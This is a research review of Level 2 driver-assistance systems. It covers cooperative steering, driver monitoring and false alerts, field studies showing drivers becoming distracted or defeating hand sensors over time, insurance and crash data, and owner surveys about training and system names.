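Victor and colleagues concluded that a car should either manage without the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver is in charge and shares control at all times. Cooperative steering is meant to do the second. Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura, in *Preventing Driver Misuse with Proactive ADAS*, argue that engineers first designed cars to follow a lane and only later considered the driver, adding cameras, hand sensors and rules for overriding the system. All three work for JTEKT, a Japanese maker of steering systems, so they have a commercial interest in a solution that involves steering.

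Shoji, Nakade and colleagues (2023), also at JTEKT, describe their version, in which the automation stays on while the driver holds the wheel, steers and lets go. The driver can also feel through the wheel where the automation is heading. In a very simple version, the power-steering motor would act like a spring that pulls the wheel towards the automation's target angle. With an invented stiffness of 0.5 newton metres per degree, a driver who pushes with 2 newton metres would turn the wheel 4 degrees from that angle, and the spring would bring it back when they let go. The same push would leave the driver steering alone in a car that switches its lane centring off at, say, 1.5 newton metres.

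A fixed spring would be too stiff for a driver swerving around a cyclist and perhaps too soft for one whose arm has slipped. The system therefore needs a rule for dividing control between the driver and the car, which Nakade, Fuchs and colleagues (2024) call arbitration in *Pairdriver® Haptics-based Collaborative Steering Control Framework for Automated Driving*. Saito, Itoh and Inagaki apply shared control to drowsy drivers in *Identifying Driver Drowsiness and Preventing Lane Departures under Partial Driving Automation*. When a driver's steering is about to take the car out of its lane, the car makes only part of the correction. In principle, checking whether the driver makes the rest would test wakefulness better than a camera image of their eyelids.

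The most direct evidence on how cooperative steering affects car owners comes from *Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 1,260 regular users of Level 2 systems from Ford, Nissan, General Motors and Tesla. The Ford and Nissan systems stayed on when the driver steered within the lane, while the other two stopped centring the car. The owners watched videos filmed from the driver's seat, one showing a clear road and the others showing their car overtaking a pickup whose trailer was touching the lane line or had been weaving across it.

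*Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) summarises the results of the survey, which was run by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. Owners with cooperative systems were 40% less likely than the other owners to say they would leave the wheel alone while passing the steady pickup, and 48% less likely when it had been weaving. They were also 26% and 29% more likely, respectively, to say they would steer to one side. These are relative differences, so "40% less likely" could mean 30% of owners instead of 50%, or 6% instead of 10%.

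Each of the two groups compared included one brand that allowed hands-free driving and one that did not, and the groups gave similar answers about their hands when the road was clear. That makes it less likely that Ford and Nissan owners are simply more cautious people. But each group covered only two brands, and Tesla owners may differ from Nissan owners in many ways that only show in situations such as a trailer starting to weave.

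Mueller's explanation is less convincing. Mueller suggests that drivers hesitate to steer if they will have to keep switching the system back on. Yet most owners in every group, including the Tesla and General Motors owners, believed that their system stayed on when they steered. People who don't know that steering switches the system off can hardly be avoiding steering for that reason. Mueller answers that the design may influence drivers implicitly, whatever they believe about it. That is possible, since people often form habits without knowing why, but the survey can't confirm it.

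A bigger weakness is that the owners only described what they would do. The video directed their attention to the trailer, and the question prompted them to think about intervening. On the road they would first have to notice the trailer, perhaps after an hour of seeing nothing of interest, and then act before it was too late. The Volvo drivers show the risk of relying on such answers, because they had all learned that they must step in when the car failed to react, and would presumably have said so if asked. A proper test of cooperative steering would repeat the Volvo experiment's half-hour drive and garbage bag, giving half the drivers a system that lets them steer and half one that switches off when they do.

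Another approach is to have people drive and use automation as a backup. In a simulator study with 91 participants, de Winter and others at Delft University of Technology compared people driving this way with people supervising automation. The backup turns on when an eye tracker finds the driver distracted, and the car does not announce this, so that drivers have less reason to rely on it. People no longer have to supervise automation, but they also lose the relief from steering that many buyers are paying for.

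### False alarms, annoyance and privacy

A monitoring system classifies so many glances that even a low error rate produces many false alerts. Drivers in the second Volvo experiment looked away about 664 times an hour, and only about three of those glances lasted more than 4 seconds. If a camera system mistook 1% of all glances for long distractions (a hypothetical rate), it would issue nearly seven false alerts an hour, more than twice the number of genuine ones, and drivers would have good reason to stop taking the alerts seriously.

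The monitoring system's accuracy also limits how lenient a carmaker can be. Seeing Machines' *European NCAP Driver State Monitoring Protocols* (2026) explains that a carmaker may want to allow more time for looking at a mirror than at a passenger, but the two zones are often close together. A system that cannot tell them apart has to apply the 3-second limit to both, which bothers drivers checking their mirrors. Seeing Machines sells driver monitoring, so it benefits if carmakers believe this, but the reasoning is sound.

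Driver monitoring is less reliable for some people than for others. In a 2018 simulator study, *Adaptive automation*, the eye tracker lost track of some drivers' eyes more often than others'. Even if a system's average error rate is low, a small group of owners could therefore get constant, needless reminders to pay attention.

Euro NCAP now has its test drivers note irrelevant alerts on public roads, such as a distraction alert while they are looking straight ahead, and it may withhold points if drivers would find a system unacceptable. It also lets carmakers silence distraction warnings for the rest of a journey once the driver has acknowledged the first, provided that the car responds to distraction in some other way. For example, the car can trigger the collision warning or emergency braking at least 0.2 seconds earlier when the driver is looking elsewhere. At 80 km/h, a car travels 4.4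 metres in that time. This earlier response doesn't annoy drivers during ordinary driving, but it would not have helped the Volvo drivers who were watching the obstacle, because the system would have counted them as attentive.

Annoyance matters for safety because annoyed drivers may turn the monitoring off, not use the automation, or deceive the sensors. Some drivers deliberately defeat monitoring, and IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation* (2024) includes checks of how well systems resist this. Combining a camera with a hand sensor should make monitoring harder to defeat, but also adds a second source of false alarms.

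Drivers may also object to having a camera pointed at their face, however accurate it is. A distraction timer using the 10-in-30 rule only has to store half a minute of gaze directions, and the car can discard the images immediately. Detecting drowsiness requires a longer record, and crash investigators, insurers and employers would all have uses for a permanent one. A carmaker that processes the images in the car and deletes them can offer the same reminders with much less intrusion, but it will have less evidence about whether the reminders work or what the driver was doing before a crash.

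## Observed behaviour and crash rates in everyday driving

A half-hour drive on a test track is too short for most people to get used to the car. In field studies, researchers lend people a car, or put cameras in the one they own, and record them for days or months as they commute, eat and answer messages. These studies cover too few miles to measure crash rates, so researchers use insurance claims and police reports for that. Those records cover many cars but contain almost no information about what the driver was doing.

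### How field studies work

The AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lends volunteers cars with cameras pointed at the driver's face, the driver's seat, the screen and the road ahead. Other devices log the car's position and the data passing between its electronic systems, which show when the automation is on. Trained annotators watch the video and label where the driver is looking, the position of the driver's hands and any other activity. In *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), annotators labelled the video frame by frame, and a senior annotator checked a random 30% of the clips.

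In about a third of the clips of ordinary attention reminders, darkness or sunglasses prevented the annotators from coding where the driver was looking. The same was true of 11 of the 16 clips that ended in a lockout, so the gaze data are least complete for the most serious lapses.

Drivers choose when to use the automation, so comparing automated with manual driving mixes the effect of the automation with people's reasons for using it. For example, a driver who wants to eat a sandwich may switch it on first, or may switch it on along an empty, straight stretch where they would have eaten the sandwich anyway. Researchers can remove part of this bias by counting only motorway driving, but some motorway miles are still much easier than others.

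### A month with Volvo's Pilot Assist

For *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) lent ten people a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a hands-on Level 2 system. The longer they used it, the more likely they were to handle a phone or take both hands off the wheel. According to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, the likelihood that a driver would seem disengaged more than doubled over the month. The drivers were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as they were when driving manually.

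*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed data from these ten drivers as group A and added two more groups. Volvo dealers had updated the cars' software twice during the project, without the researchers asking. Group B drove after the first update, which kept lane centring on more continuously, for instance past exits with no lane lines. Group C drove after the second, which added urgent colours and tones to the reminders to steer. The study appeared in a journal in 2025 as *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*.

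The table gives the share of motorway time that drivers spent on visual-manual activities, which include holding or using a phone, pressing the car's controls, eating, grooming and reaching for things.

| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
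| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

IIHS reported in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that all three groups did these activities more often with Pilot Assist than without it. This was true in the second fortnight but not over the whole month. Over the month, weighted by hours driven, group A spent about 11% of its Pilot Assist time and 14% of its manual time on these activities, and group B spent about 11% and 12%.

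Groups A and B also hardly used the system. Group B's 24.7% comes from about 0.6 hours of driving shared among ten people. That is roughly nine minutes of activity, nearly all of it eating, grooming and the like, and one or two long meals could account for it. The finding about hands is no more reliable. In the later analysis, group A had both hands off the wheel for 6.2% of its Pilot Assist time in the second fortnight, or about four minutes, and group B almost never let go.

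Group C is more informative because it drove for 26 hours with Pilot Assist. Its drivers were busy with something else for about a third of that time, roughly twice the share when they drove manually. In the first fortnight, their odds of a visual-manual activity were 2.25 times as high with Pilot Assist as without (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 4.58). In the second fortnight the ratio was only 1.34 (0.69 to 2.59), but an average from nine drivers who differ a lot from each other is imprecise. The activities were also not equally dangerous. Across all its motorway driving, group C held a phone 9% of the time but manipulated one only 0.5% of the time.

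Groups A and B seem to have been cautious at first and bolder later, as one would expect if trust grows when nothing goes wrong. But people may also have got used to the cameras, since Groups A and C did more of these things in the second fortnight even when driving manually. *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* (Cooper et al., 2023) reports a similar pattern over six to eight weeks. Its 30 drivers sent few text messages in the first week and many more afterwards, and this difference alone may explain the apparent effect of experience.

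Unlike Pilot Assist, adaptive cruise control had little effect on the time drivers spent on other activities. With cruise control alone, group C spent 18.7% and then 17.9% of its time on them, close to its figures for manual driving. Drivers apparently take up other activities mainly when the car also steers, which gives some support to designs that keep them steering.

### Longer looks away from the road

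In Gaspar and Carney (2019), *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention*, ten people commuted in a Tesla Model S for a week and used Autopilot on a busy interstate as much as they felt comfortable with. They looked at the road 74% of the time and at the instrument panel 13%. With Autopilot on, the average total time spent looking away in a cluster of glances was no different, but the longest single glances and the longest clusters were longer. Risk can rise even when the average stays the same, because a driver who looks away once for ten seconds is more likely to miss a car braking ahead than one who looks away ten times for one second.

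Morando and others at MIT found the same shift towards longer glances in Tesla owners' cars. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (2021) analyses 290 occasions when a driver switched Autopilot off in ordinary motorway driving. With Autopilot on, drivers made fewer driving-related glances, such as mirror checks, and 22% of their non-driving glances down or at the central screen lasted more than two seconds. The blog Daily Quiddity (2021) puts that figure at 4% without Autopilot. Two seconds is the limit for a single glance in American guidelines on distraction from in-car electronics.

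These glances come from the moments around a decision to take over, so they may not be typical of a whole journey. *Visual attention and steering wheel control* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2021), which recorded 16 Tesla owners, also covers the moments after drivers switch Autopilot on and the steady stretch before they take over. Immediately after drivers engaged Autopilot, the share of glances down or to the screen rose above 18%, and hands-free driving rose by 32%.

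A vigilance decrement builds up over tens of minutes, so it cannot explain a change that comes as soon as the system is on. These owners presumably decided that it was now safe enough to look away, which is closer to Moray's account of a supervisor who rations attention.

### What drivers learned from the reminders

Mueller and colleagues gave 14 people who had never used partial automation an hour and a half of training each, then followed them through a month with a 2020 Tesla Model 3. At the time, Autopilot judged attention only by the force on the steering wheel, although the car had a camera facing the driver. It first displayed a silent icon and a flashing blue light to prompt the driver to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver did not respond in time, usually within 15 seconds, it added tones, and finally it slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the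 trip.

The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 reminders, about one every three miles.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that stayed at the first stage, per 1,000 Autopilot miles | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 Autopilot miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Driver had a hand on the wheel when the reminder began | 80% | 43% |
| Lockouts (all drivers together) | 9 | 1 |

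Drivers learned to respond to reminders before the tones began. In week 4, they took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner after a reminder than in week 1. Most stopped the reminder by nudging the wheel, using a knee or another part of the body in about 3% of cases. Some used the scroll buttons on the steering wheel, which Autopilot also accepted. In the seconds around first-stage reminders, the share of time drivers spent on activities unrelated to driving rose by 9 percentage points over the month.

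The reminders, meant to bring drivers' attention back to the road, did not increase the time they spent looking at it. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time before a first-stage reminder and 74% of the time afterwards. During the reminder the figure fell to 56%, because they looked at the central screen where the icon was. The reminders had slightly more effect on hand position. Drivers had no hands on the wheel for 48% of the time before the reminder and 35% after it.

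More than half of the first-stage reminders went to drivers who already had a hand on the wheel but were not turning it enough for the sensor to detect. Those drivers learned that Autopilot required a nudge. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, draws much the same conclusion in IIHS's summary, saying that people who learn that paying attention means nudging the wheel will nudge it.

On a more favourable reading, the reminders may have limited how long drivers stayed absorbed in something else, since a driver who answers a silent light in three seconds must be looking up fairly often. Fewer long lapses in attention could outweigh an increase in short ones. By week 4, drivers were also looking less at the screen around the reminders and more at other places inside the car, so the share of time they spent looking at the road can hardly have changed. To settle this, researchers would need a group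 driving without reminders, and video of whole trips rather than just the seconds around an alert.

Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to four, two and one in the next three weeks. Mueller and colleagues take this as a sign that lockouts deter misuse, but 12 of the 16 lockouts happened to one driver, so the fall mostly reflects that driver's behaviour. Three of the four drivers who were locked out tried to switch Autopilot back on, and two of them did so within two seconds at least once. They may not have seen or understood the message. In eight of the nine lockouts where the video showed the driver's hands, a hand was already on the wheel when the first reminder appeared, so some of these drivers may have thought they were complying.

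Volvo's stronger reminders had a similarly narrow effect, if any. Group C's hands-free spells with Pilot Assist lasted about 4 seconds on average, compared with 11 seconds for group A in its second fortnight. Volvo told the researchers that it would expect this from the updates, which also let drivers steer more without switching off the lane centring. Yet group C was the most distracted of the three groups. Both carmakers monitored drivers' hands, and drivers adapted to that. A gaze camera would probably set a more useful minimum, but the Volvo test-track experiments suggest that drivers can adapt to that too.

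### Where the studies conflict

Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, pooled 41 studies that compared Level 2 with manual driving. Nineteen of the studies took place on real roads and 22 in simulators, with 1,482 participants in total. The table gives differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. Positive numbers mean more of the behaviour or workload with Level 2.

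| Outcome | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | −0.04 | −0.15 to 0.08 |
| Looking away from the road and mirrors | 0.51 | 0.29 to 0.73 |
| Secondary tasks, all studies | 0.28 | 0.05 to 0.51 |
| Secondary tasks, simulators only | 0.76 | 0.48 to 1.03 |
| Secondary tasks, real roads only | 0.11 | −0.07 to 0.29 |

The gaze result is the firmest. It held when Vasta and Biondi left out glances at the instrument panel, which matters because checking the panel to see whether the system is still on is part of the driver's job. They also found no sign that journals had favoured positive results on gaze, but did find such signs for workload and secondary tasks.

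The evidence on secondary tasks is less clear. The overall increase comes mostly from three simulator samples, and the seven real-road samples show no reliable increase. This need not contradict the Volvo results. The pooled figure includes the 2021 Volvo study as one that found no overall difference, and an average over the whole study would show little if drivers were careful in the first fortnight and careless in the second. Experience could explain other conflicts. Naujoks and colleagues (2016) found no overall difference on the road, but drivers who already knew such systems took on more tasks when the automation was running. Dunn and colleagues (2021) found more visual and manual tasks under Level 2 in a sample of 30 drivers but no difference in a sample of 120.

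Individual studies disagree on whether drivers find supervising automation easier or harder than driving. The reports that it is harder are consistent with Bainbridge's view that monitoring is also work. Stapel and colleagues (2019) found that only people with experience of automation rated supervising as easier. Vasta and Biondi found that drivers reported less workload with Level 2 automation when researchers gave them a second task, but not when they only had to supervise.

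Studies disagree about whether Level 2 drivers are overloaded or underloaded, partly because of how they measure workload. In one common test, the driver responds to a light, sound or vibration every few seconds, and researchers have usually interpreted slow responses as a sign of heavy workload. But bored, drowsy drivers also respond slowly, so slow responses alone can't show whether a driver is overloaded or underloaded.

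### Insurance claims and police reports

Drivers who look away more should crash more often, unless the car's steady lane keeping and longer following distances prevent as many crashes as the inattention causes. Field studies cannot show which effect is larger. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), IIHS's sister organisation, studies the question using claims data from insurers that cover 85% of private vehicles in the United States.

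The Nissan Rogue made a good test case because, according to HLDI, Nissan introduced adaptive cruise control before its Level 2 system, ProPILOT Assist. HLDI could therefore separate their effects from those of features such as automatic emergency braking. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) later compared police-reported crash rates for the same models in 17 states. IIHS (2024) summarises both sets of results. The table compares Rogues from 2017 to 2019 with similar cars that lacked the equipment.

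| Equipment | Claims for damage to other vehicles | Police-reported front-to-rear crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Collision warning and emergency braking | 8% lower | 49% lower |
| The same plus adaptive cruise control | No further reduction | 54% lower |
| The same plus ProPILOT Assist | No further reduction | 62% lower |

The police figures are larger partly because they exclude crashes the equipment could not prevent. They also seem to show a benefit from Level 2, since cars with ProPILOT Assist had about 17% fewer front-to-rear crashes than those with adaptive cruise control alone.

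Neither data set records whether the system was on. HLDI's claims data also omit the type of road, so a scrape in a car park counts the same as a motorway collision. Suppose owners used Level 2 on journeys that would otherwise produce a hypothetical 5% of their claims. Halving crashes on those journeys would reduce total claims by only 2.5%, and doubling them would increase total claims by 5%. HLDI could easily miss either change, so its finding of no further reduction does not rule out a benefit or a harm.

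Cicchino partly addressed this by comparing crashes on motorways with crashes on slow roads. If lane centring prevented crashes, the reduction should be larger on motorways, where people mostly use it. Below 37 mph, ProPILOT Assist centres the car only when there is another vehicle to follow. The reduction was the same on both kinds of road, so something else about these cars or their owners probably explains it.

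Headlights are a likely explanation for the difference in crash rates. Rogues of those years had poor headlights unless the buyer chose a premium package, and cars with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have better ones. Cicchino found that the differences in crash rates were largest in the dark. In separate research, IIHS found that vehicles with headlights it rates acceptable have about 15% fewer single-vehicle crashes at night than those with headlights it rates poor.

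Data on BMWs and Minis from 2013 to 2017 provided no better evidence that Level 2 improves safety. Cars with collision warning and emergency braking had 13% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles, and cars that also had adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer. HLDI detected no further reduction from BMW's Level 2 system. Cicchino found no significant effect of Level 2 on lane departures, and could not study front-to-rear crashes in these cars because those with Level 2 also had a better collision-prevention system.

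Harkey concluded that partial automation is a convenience feature "like power windows or heated seats". The data support calling it a convenience feature better than they support the comparison. These studies have not shown that Level 2 prevents crashes, so they give carmakers no basis for selling it as a safety feature. But they also could not rule out that it causes some crashes, and unlike heated seats, it can tempt drivers to pick up a phone. The cars studied are now old, and current systems may do better or worse.

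The newest claims study, HLDI's *2015–23 Mazda advanced driver assistance systems*, covers six bundles of features. Claims Journal's *HLDI* (2026) reports that the benefits grew as Mazda combined and updated the features. Every bundle includes automatic emergency braking, which reduces claims by itself, so a lower claim rate for a whole bundle does not show whether Level 2 features reduce claims.

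### Carmakers' own crash rates

A carmaker whose cars send data back to it can check whether a Level 2 system was on, which the Highway Loss Data Institute cannot do. Tesla has published quarterly safety reports based on such data, according to the Indian newspaper Free Press Journal. Crash rates with the system on are still hard to compare with those for other driving, because Level 2 systems are used mostly on motorways, and Mueller and colleagues point out that motorways have the lowest fatal crash rates of any kind of road.

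A hypothetical example shows how much road type can skew a comparison of crash rates. Suppose there is one crash per 4 million miles on motorways and one per million on other roads, whether or not the automation is on. Drivers use the automation only on motorways, but 20% of their manual miles are on motorways too. The automated miles then have one crash per 4 million, and the manual miles have about one per 1.2 million. The carmaker could truthfully advertise 3.4 times as many miles per crash with the automation on, even though the system prevents no crashes.

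Comparing only motorway miles would remove most of this gap, but not all. Drivers tend to take over for roadworks, heavy rain and awkward junctions, so the hard parts of the same motorway are counted as manual driving. A company that compares its cars with the national average is also comparing newer cars with older ones, and its own customers with all drivers. The crash count also depends on how the company classifies a crash in which the driver grabs the wheel half a second before impact. If it records such crashes as manual, the system looks safer the more often it leaves emergencies to the driver.

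A convincing comparison of crash rates would use the same models on the same stretches of road in similar weather, with the system on and off, and would count any crash that began while the system was on. Even then, the rate would measure the car and its driver together, so it would not show that the car would be safe with a less attentive driver.

### Training, design and crashes

None of the field studies above measured whether training or a change of interface reduced crashes. The Volvo project came closest to testing either on the road, though it was not designed to. Groups A and B heard mainly about Pilot Assist's limits and where to use it. Group C heard about its benefits and watched a researcher use it first, and went on to use it more and to be more distracted. The briefing may not explain the difference, because group C also had newer software and the researchers had changed their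 recruitment to find people who drove more on motorways. *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system* (Cox, Teoh and Cicchino, 2025) surveyed 3,475 owners about a camera-based monitor, but measured use and acceptance rather than crashes.

Crashes are rare, which is the main obstacle to measuring whether training reduces them. At the rate Endsley gives for human drivers in 2015, one crash per 491,641 miles, researchers would need to repeat the month-long Autopilot study about 40 times to expect one crash. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-fifth reduction in crashes from training, they would need about 350 crashes in the untrained group, or roughly 170 million miles driven with the automation on. If each driver covered 5,000 miles a year with the automation on, the study would need about 35,000 drivers in each group for a year.

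A carmaker can change the reminders in several hundred thousand cars overnight, whereas no university can train 35,000 drivers. If the carmaker sent a new design to a randomly chosen half of those cars first and gave insurers the list, HLDI could compare the claims. The dilution problem would remain, so the carmaker would also have to disclose which crashes happened with the system on. It could deliver a training course the same way, as a tutorial that half the cars show before the driver can first switch on the system.

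## Surveys of owners and the uptake of training

A tutorial in the car can only help drivers who still have something to learn and are willing to go through it. Crash data contain little information about either condition, so researchers ask owners what they believe about their cars and offer people training to see who takes it.

### What owners think is safe

*Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2023) surveyed 604 Americans who regularly used a Level 2 system. About 200 owned Cadillacs with General Motors' Super Cruise, 200 owned Nissans or Infinitis with ProPILOT Assist, and 200 owned Teslas with Autopilot. The interviews took place by phone or online between January and November 2021. Only Super Cruise allowed hands-free driving, but all three systems required the driver to watch the road.

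*Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (IIHS, 2022) reports that 53% of Super Cruise owners, 42% of Autopilot owners and 12% of ProPILOT Assist owners said they had at some point felt comfortable letting the car drive itself without their supervision. The title goes further than the survey question, since people can feel comfortable with something they rarely do.

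A better guide to owners' mental models is what they considered safe with the system off and with it on.

| Share who called it safe | Super Cruise, off / on | ProPILOT Assist, off / on | Autopilot, off / on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texting | 2% / 60% | 2% / 14% | 3% / 32% |
| Looking away for more than a few seconds | 9% / 76% | 5% / 27% | 4% / 36% |
| Grooming, such as brushing hair | under 1% / 60% | 2% / 13% | 1% / 21% |
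| Watching videos | 1% / 17% | 2% / 5% | 3% / 16% |
| Phone calls through the car's Bluetooth | 85% / 90% | 54% / 64% | 57% / 70% |

A driver reading a message can't see a stalled car ahead, whether the automation is on or off. Somebody who thinks texting is safe only with the system on presumably believes the car will handle whatever the driver misses, or at least give a warning in time. That belief would be roughly right for a Level 3 car. Answers about Bluetooth calls, which don't take the driver's eyes off the road, changed much less.

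Part of the gap may be reasonable. A car that steers itself won't drift out of its lane during a short glance away from the road, though it can still hit something. Some people may also have meant "safer than without it" when they said "safe".

Some of the answers are hard to take literally. Six per cent of the Tesla owners said they at least sometimes slept while driving with Autopilot off. About a fifth of the Super Cruise owners who felt comfortable not watching the road said this included slow local roads, where the system did not work. Differences of a few percentage points therefore mean little, though careless answers could hardly explain a jump from 2% to 60%.

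The reasons for the differences between brands are less clear. The Cadillac owners were older than the Tesla owners, and 90% of them answered by phone, while two-thirds of the Tesla owners answered online. IIHS also points to marketing, including Super Cruise commercials in which drivers clapped along to a song. Super Cruise owners were the most likely to think it safe to look away, even though the system monitored their gaze with a camera. Perhaps owners who look away for three seconds without getting an alert conclude that doing so is safe.

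### How owners learn

Cox and colleagues asked 3,475 Subaru owners how they had learned to use the car's driver monitoring system, and let them choose several answers. The most common answer was the dealership, at 59%, followed by trial and error at 46% and the owner's manual at 45%. Only 9% chose Subaru's videos. Most of these owners were over 60, and younger owners may well read the manual less.

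Dealers are not a reliable source of training. *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020) cites blind interviews with salespeople for six brands around Boston, many of whom gave inadequate or inaccurate information about safety-critical systems.

Participants in *Consumer Driving Automation System Education*, a Virginia Tech study, found videos more entertaining and easier to understand than manuals, and several said they would watch a video first and then turn to the manual for detail. People who had seen videos or animations felt more familiar with the systems than people who had only read the manual. But participants were more sure of what a system was for than of specifics, such as its alerts and when to use it.

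### What months of driving correct

Drivers could learn well by trial and error if everyday driving exposed every mistaken belief. Carney, Gaspar and colleagues (2022), in *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models*, tested this with 39 people who had just bought their first car with adaptive cruise control, which is only half of a Level 2 system. The owners took the same test six times over about six months. It had 20 true-or-false statements and three traffic scenes in which they predicted what the car would do.

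The 37 owners who finished the study already knew what the system did, scoring 90% on its functions at the start and 88% at the end. Their average score on its limitations rose from 58% to 66%, about one more correct answer out of 15, which could be due to chance. Their confidence rose more clearly, from 71% to 84% on a scale where 25% meant no confidence. AAA (2022) correctly summarised the study as showing that many drivers' understanding had improved, but the summary omits how many became more confident without becoming better informed.

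Twelve of the 37 owners ended the study very confident, but with an average score of only 67%. Their confidence had risen by 19 points, while their scores had fallen by 4. Another 18 finished with high scores, after improving by 15 to 25 points. Carney and colleagues take this to mean that some owners learn from experience and others don't. But they sorted people by their results in the last test, so those who happened to do well that day would look like learners even if scores varied only at random.

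Ordinary owners may learn less than the owners in this study did. Repeating the same test gives people a reason to look up the answers, and the researchers also asked every week whether the car had done anything confusing.

After six months, the owners still knew less than a group in an earlier experiment who had received a short but thorough introduction. That comparison makes the training look somewhat more effective than it was, because the researchers had partly selected the earlier group for its good understanding.

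Singer and Jenness describe a study by Beggiato and others (2015) that helps explain why some misconceptions persist. Fifteen people learned how adaptive cruise control worked, then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their understanding and trust developed mostly in the first five drives, or about three and a half hours. They tended to forget limitations they had learned about but never encountered on the road. Carney and colleagues cite another study, by Novakazi and others (2020), in which drivers came to understand their system through situations that challenged their beliefs about it.

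Experience therefore corrects the beliefs that ordinary driving tests. A driver whose cruise control brakes late behind lorries every day soon notices. But a driver could believe for years that a Mustang Mach-E brakes for stationary vehicles at any speed, because ordinary driving rarely tests that belief.

### Names and sales talk

Some misconceptions start before the first drive. Singer and Jenness reviewed surveys in which people associated the name Autopilot with more automation than the names of other Level 2 systems, and were more likely to think secondary tasks were safe with it. But they may have been reacting to what they had heard about Tesla as much as to the name. The name has since led to legal action.

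Singer and Jenness avoided this problem by inventing two names for one system. They recruited 90 people around Washington, DC, who had never driven a car with Level 2 automation, and covered the badges on a Cadillac equipped with Super Cruise. Half the participants learned about "DriveAssist" and half about "AutonoDrive", from a printed guide, a video or a demonstration on the road. Both versions of the training gave the same safety information, and neither contained anything false.

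The two sets of materials differed in more than the system's name, however. The DriveAssist materials stressed the system's limits and the driver's responsibility. The AutonoDrive guide had a photo of a driver smiling with both hands behind her head, and the narrator of its video read out the limits quickly in a flat voice. The experiment therefore shows the combined effect of the name and the rest of the materials, but not how much of it came from the name.

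After the training, all but two of the 90 participants knew that they had to pay attention to the road at all times. Yet the AutonoDrive group was more confident that the car would avoid a collision in each of the eight situations the researchers described, such as a deer walking towards the lane. This group was also more willing to eat or talk on a handheld phone while using the system. People can evidently know the rule and still overestimate what the car can do. Many of the owners who called texting safe may have known that the manual forbids it. Training that only teaches drivers their responsibilities could leave them believing that texting is safe.

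Everyone then drove about 31 miles of motorway with the system. The AutonoDrive group kept both hands off the wheel 88% of the time, compared with 77% for the DriveAssist group. Super Cruise allows hands-free driving, so this is a sign of confidence rather than misuse.

After the drive, the two groups' beliefs were closer, differing on only three of the eight collision situations, because the DriveAssist group had become more confident and less accurate. The share of that group who wrongly thought the car would slow down for a tight curve if the set speed was too high rose from 27% to 62%. They had driven in daylight on a dry road with little traffic, where almost nothing could have shown them they were wrong.

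In an earlier and more encouraging simulator experiment, Beggiato and Krems (2013) gave 51 people an accurate, a flattering or an overly negative description of adaptive cruise control, then had them drive with it three times over six weeks. Their beliefs about the system became more accurate. The group given the flattering description lost trust from drive to drive and ended up trusting the system least. A carmaker that exaggerates may therefore lose its customers' trust, but only if they run into the limits it played down.

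In Singer and Jenness's experiment, 42% of the AutonoDrive group said the name made the system sound more capable than it was. Singer and Jenness suggest that branding may influence people even when they recognize the exaggeration, but the participants who recognized it may not have been the ones who overestimated the car.

Zhang and colleagues count this experiment in favour of training in a car, but in the demonstration participants only watched a researcher drive. When the system later handed back control without advance notice, those who had seen the demonstration were the least likely to take the wheel within four seconds. Some of them may have been waiting for the researcher beside them to react, but so may some participants in the other groups.

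Many people in the industry also think that advertising misleads drivers. In a July 2026 Economist Enterprise survey of more than 1,000 transport specialists in ten countries, reported in Claims Journal's *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (2026), two-thirds believed that advertising overstated what driver-assistance systems can do, and 30% named misunderstanding or misuse of them as the leading cause of safety problems. These are opinions rather than measurements. The Italian brake maker Brembo paid for the survey and has little reason to object to a finding that drivers are a bigger risk than mechanical faults.

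### Training that drivers chose to take

Most training experiments require participants to complete the training, but owners can ignore it. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (2025) describes a project with Virginia Tech to find training that drivers would choose to use.

The work began with a one-day workshop at which experts discussed four ideas for training drivers: a booklet or flip-book, a video shown on the car's central screen while parked, an in-car demonstration by a person, and interactive training during a drive. The experts saw strengths and weaknesses in each, and stressed that any training should follow what is known about how adults learn and what motivates them.

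The researchers then held four focus groups with owners of cars with partial automation. These owners had learned mainly by trial and error, mostly in the car or with family and friends. They wanted training that was widely available and easy to use, let them go at their own pace, and made clear how the technology works. Although they preferred learning in the car, they did not want someone such as a dealer to demonstrate the technology.

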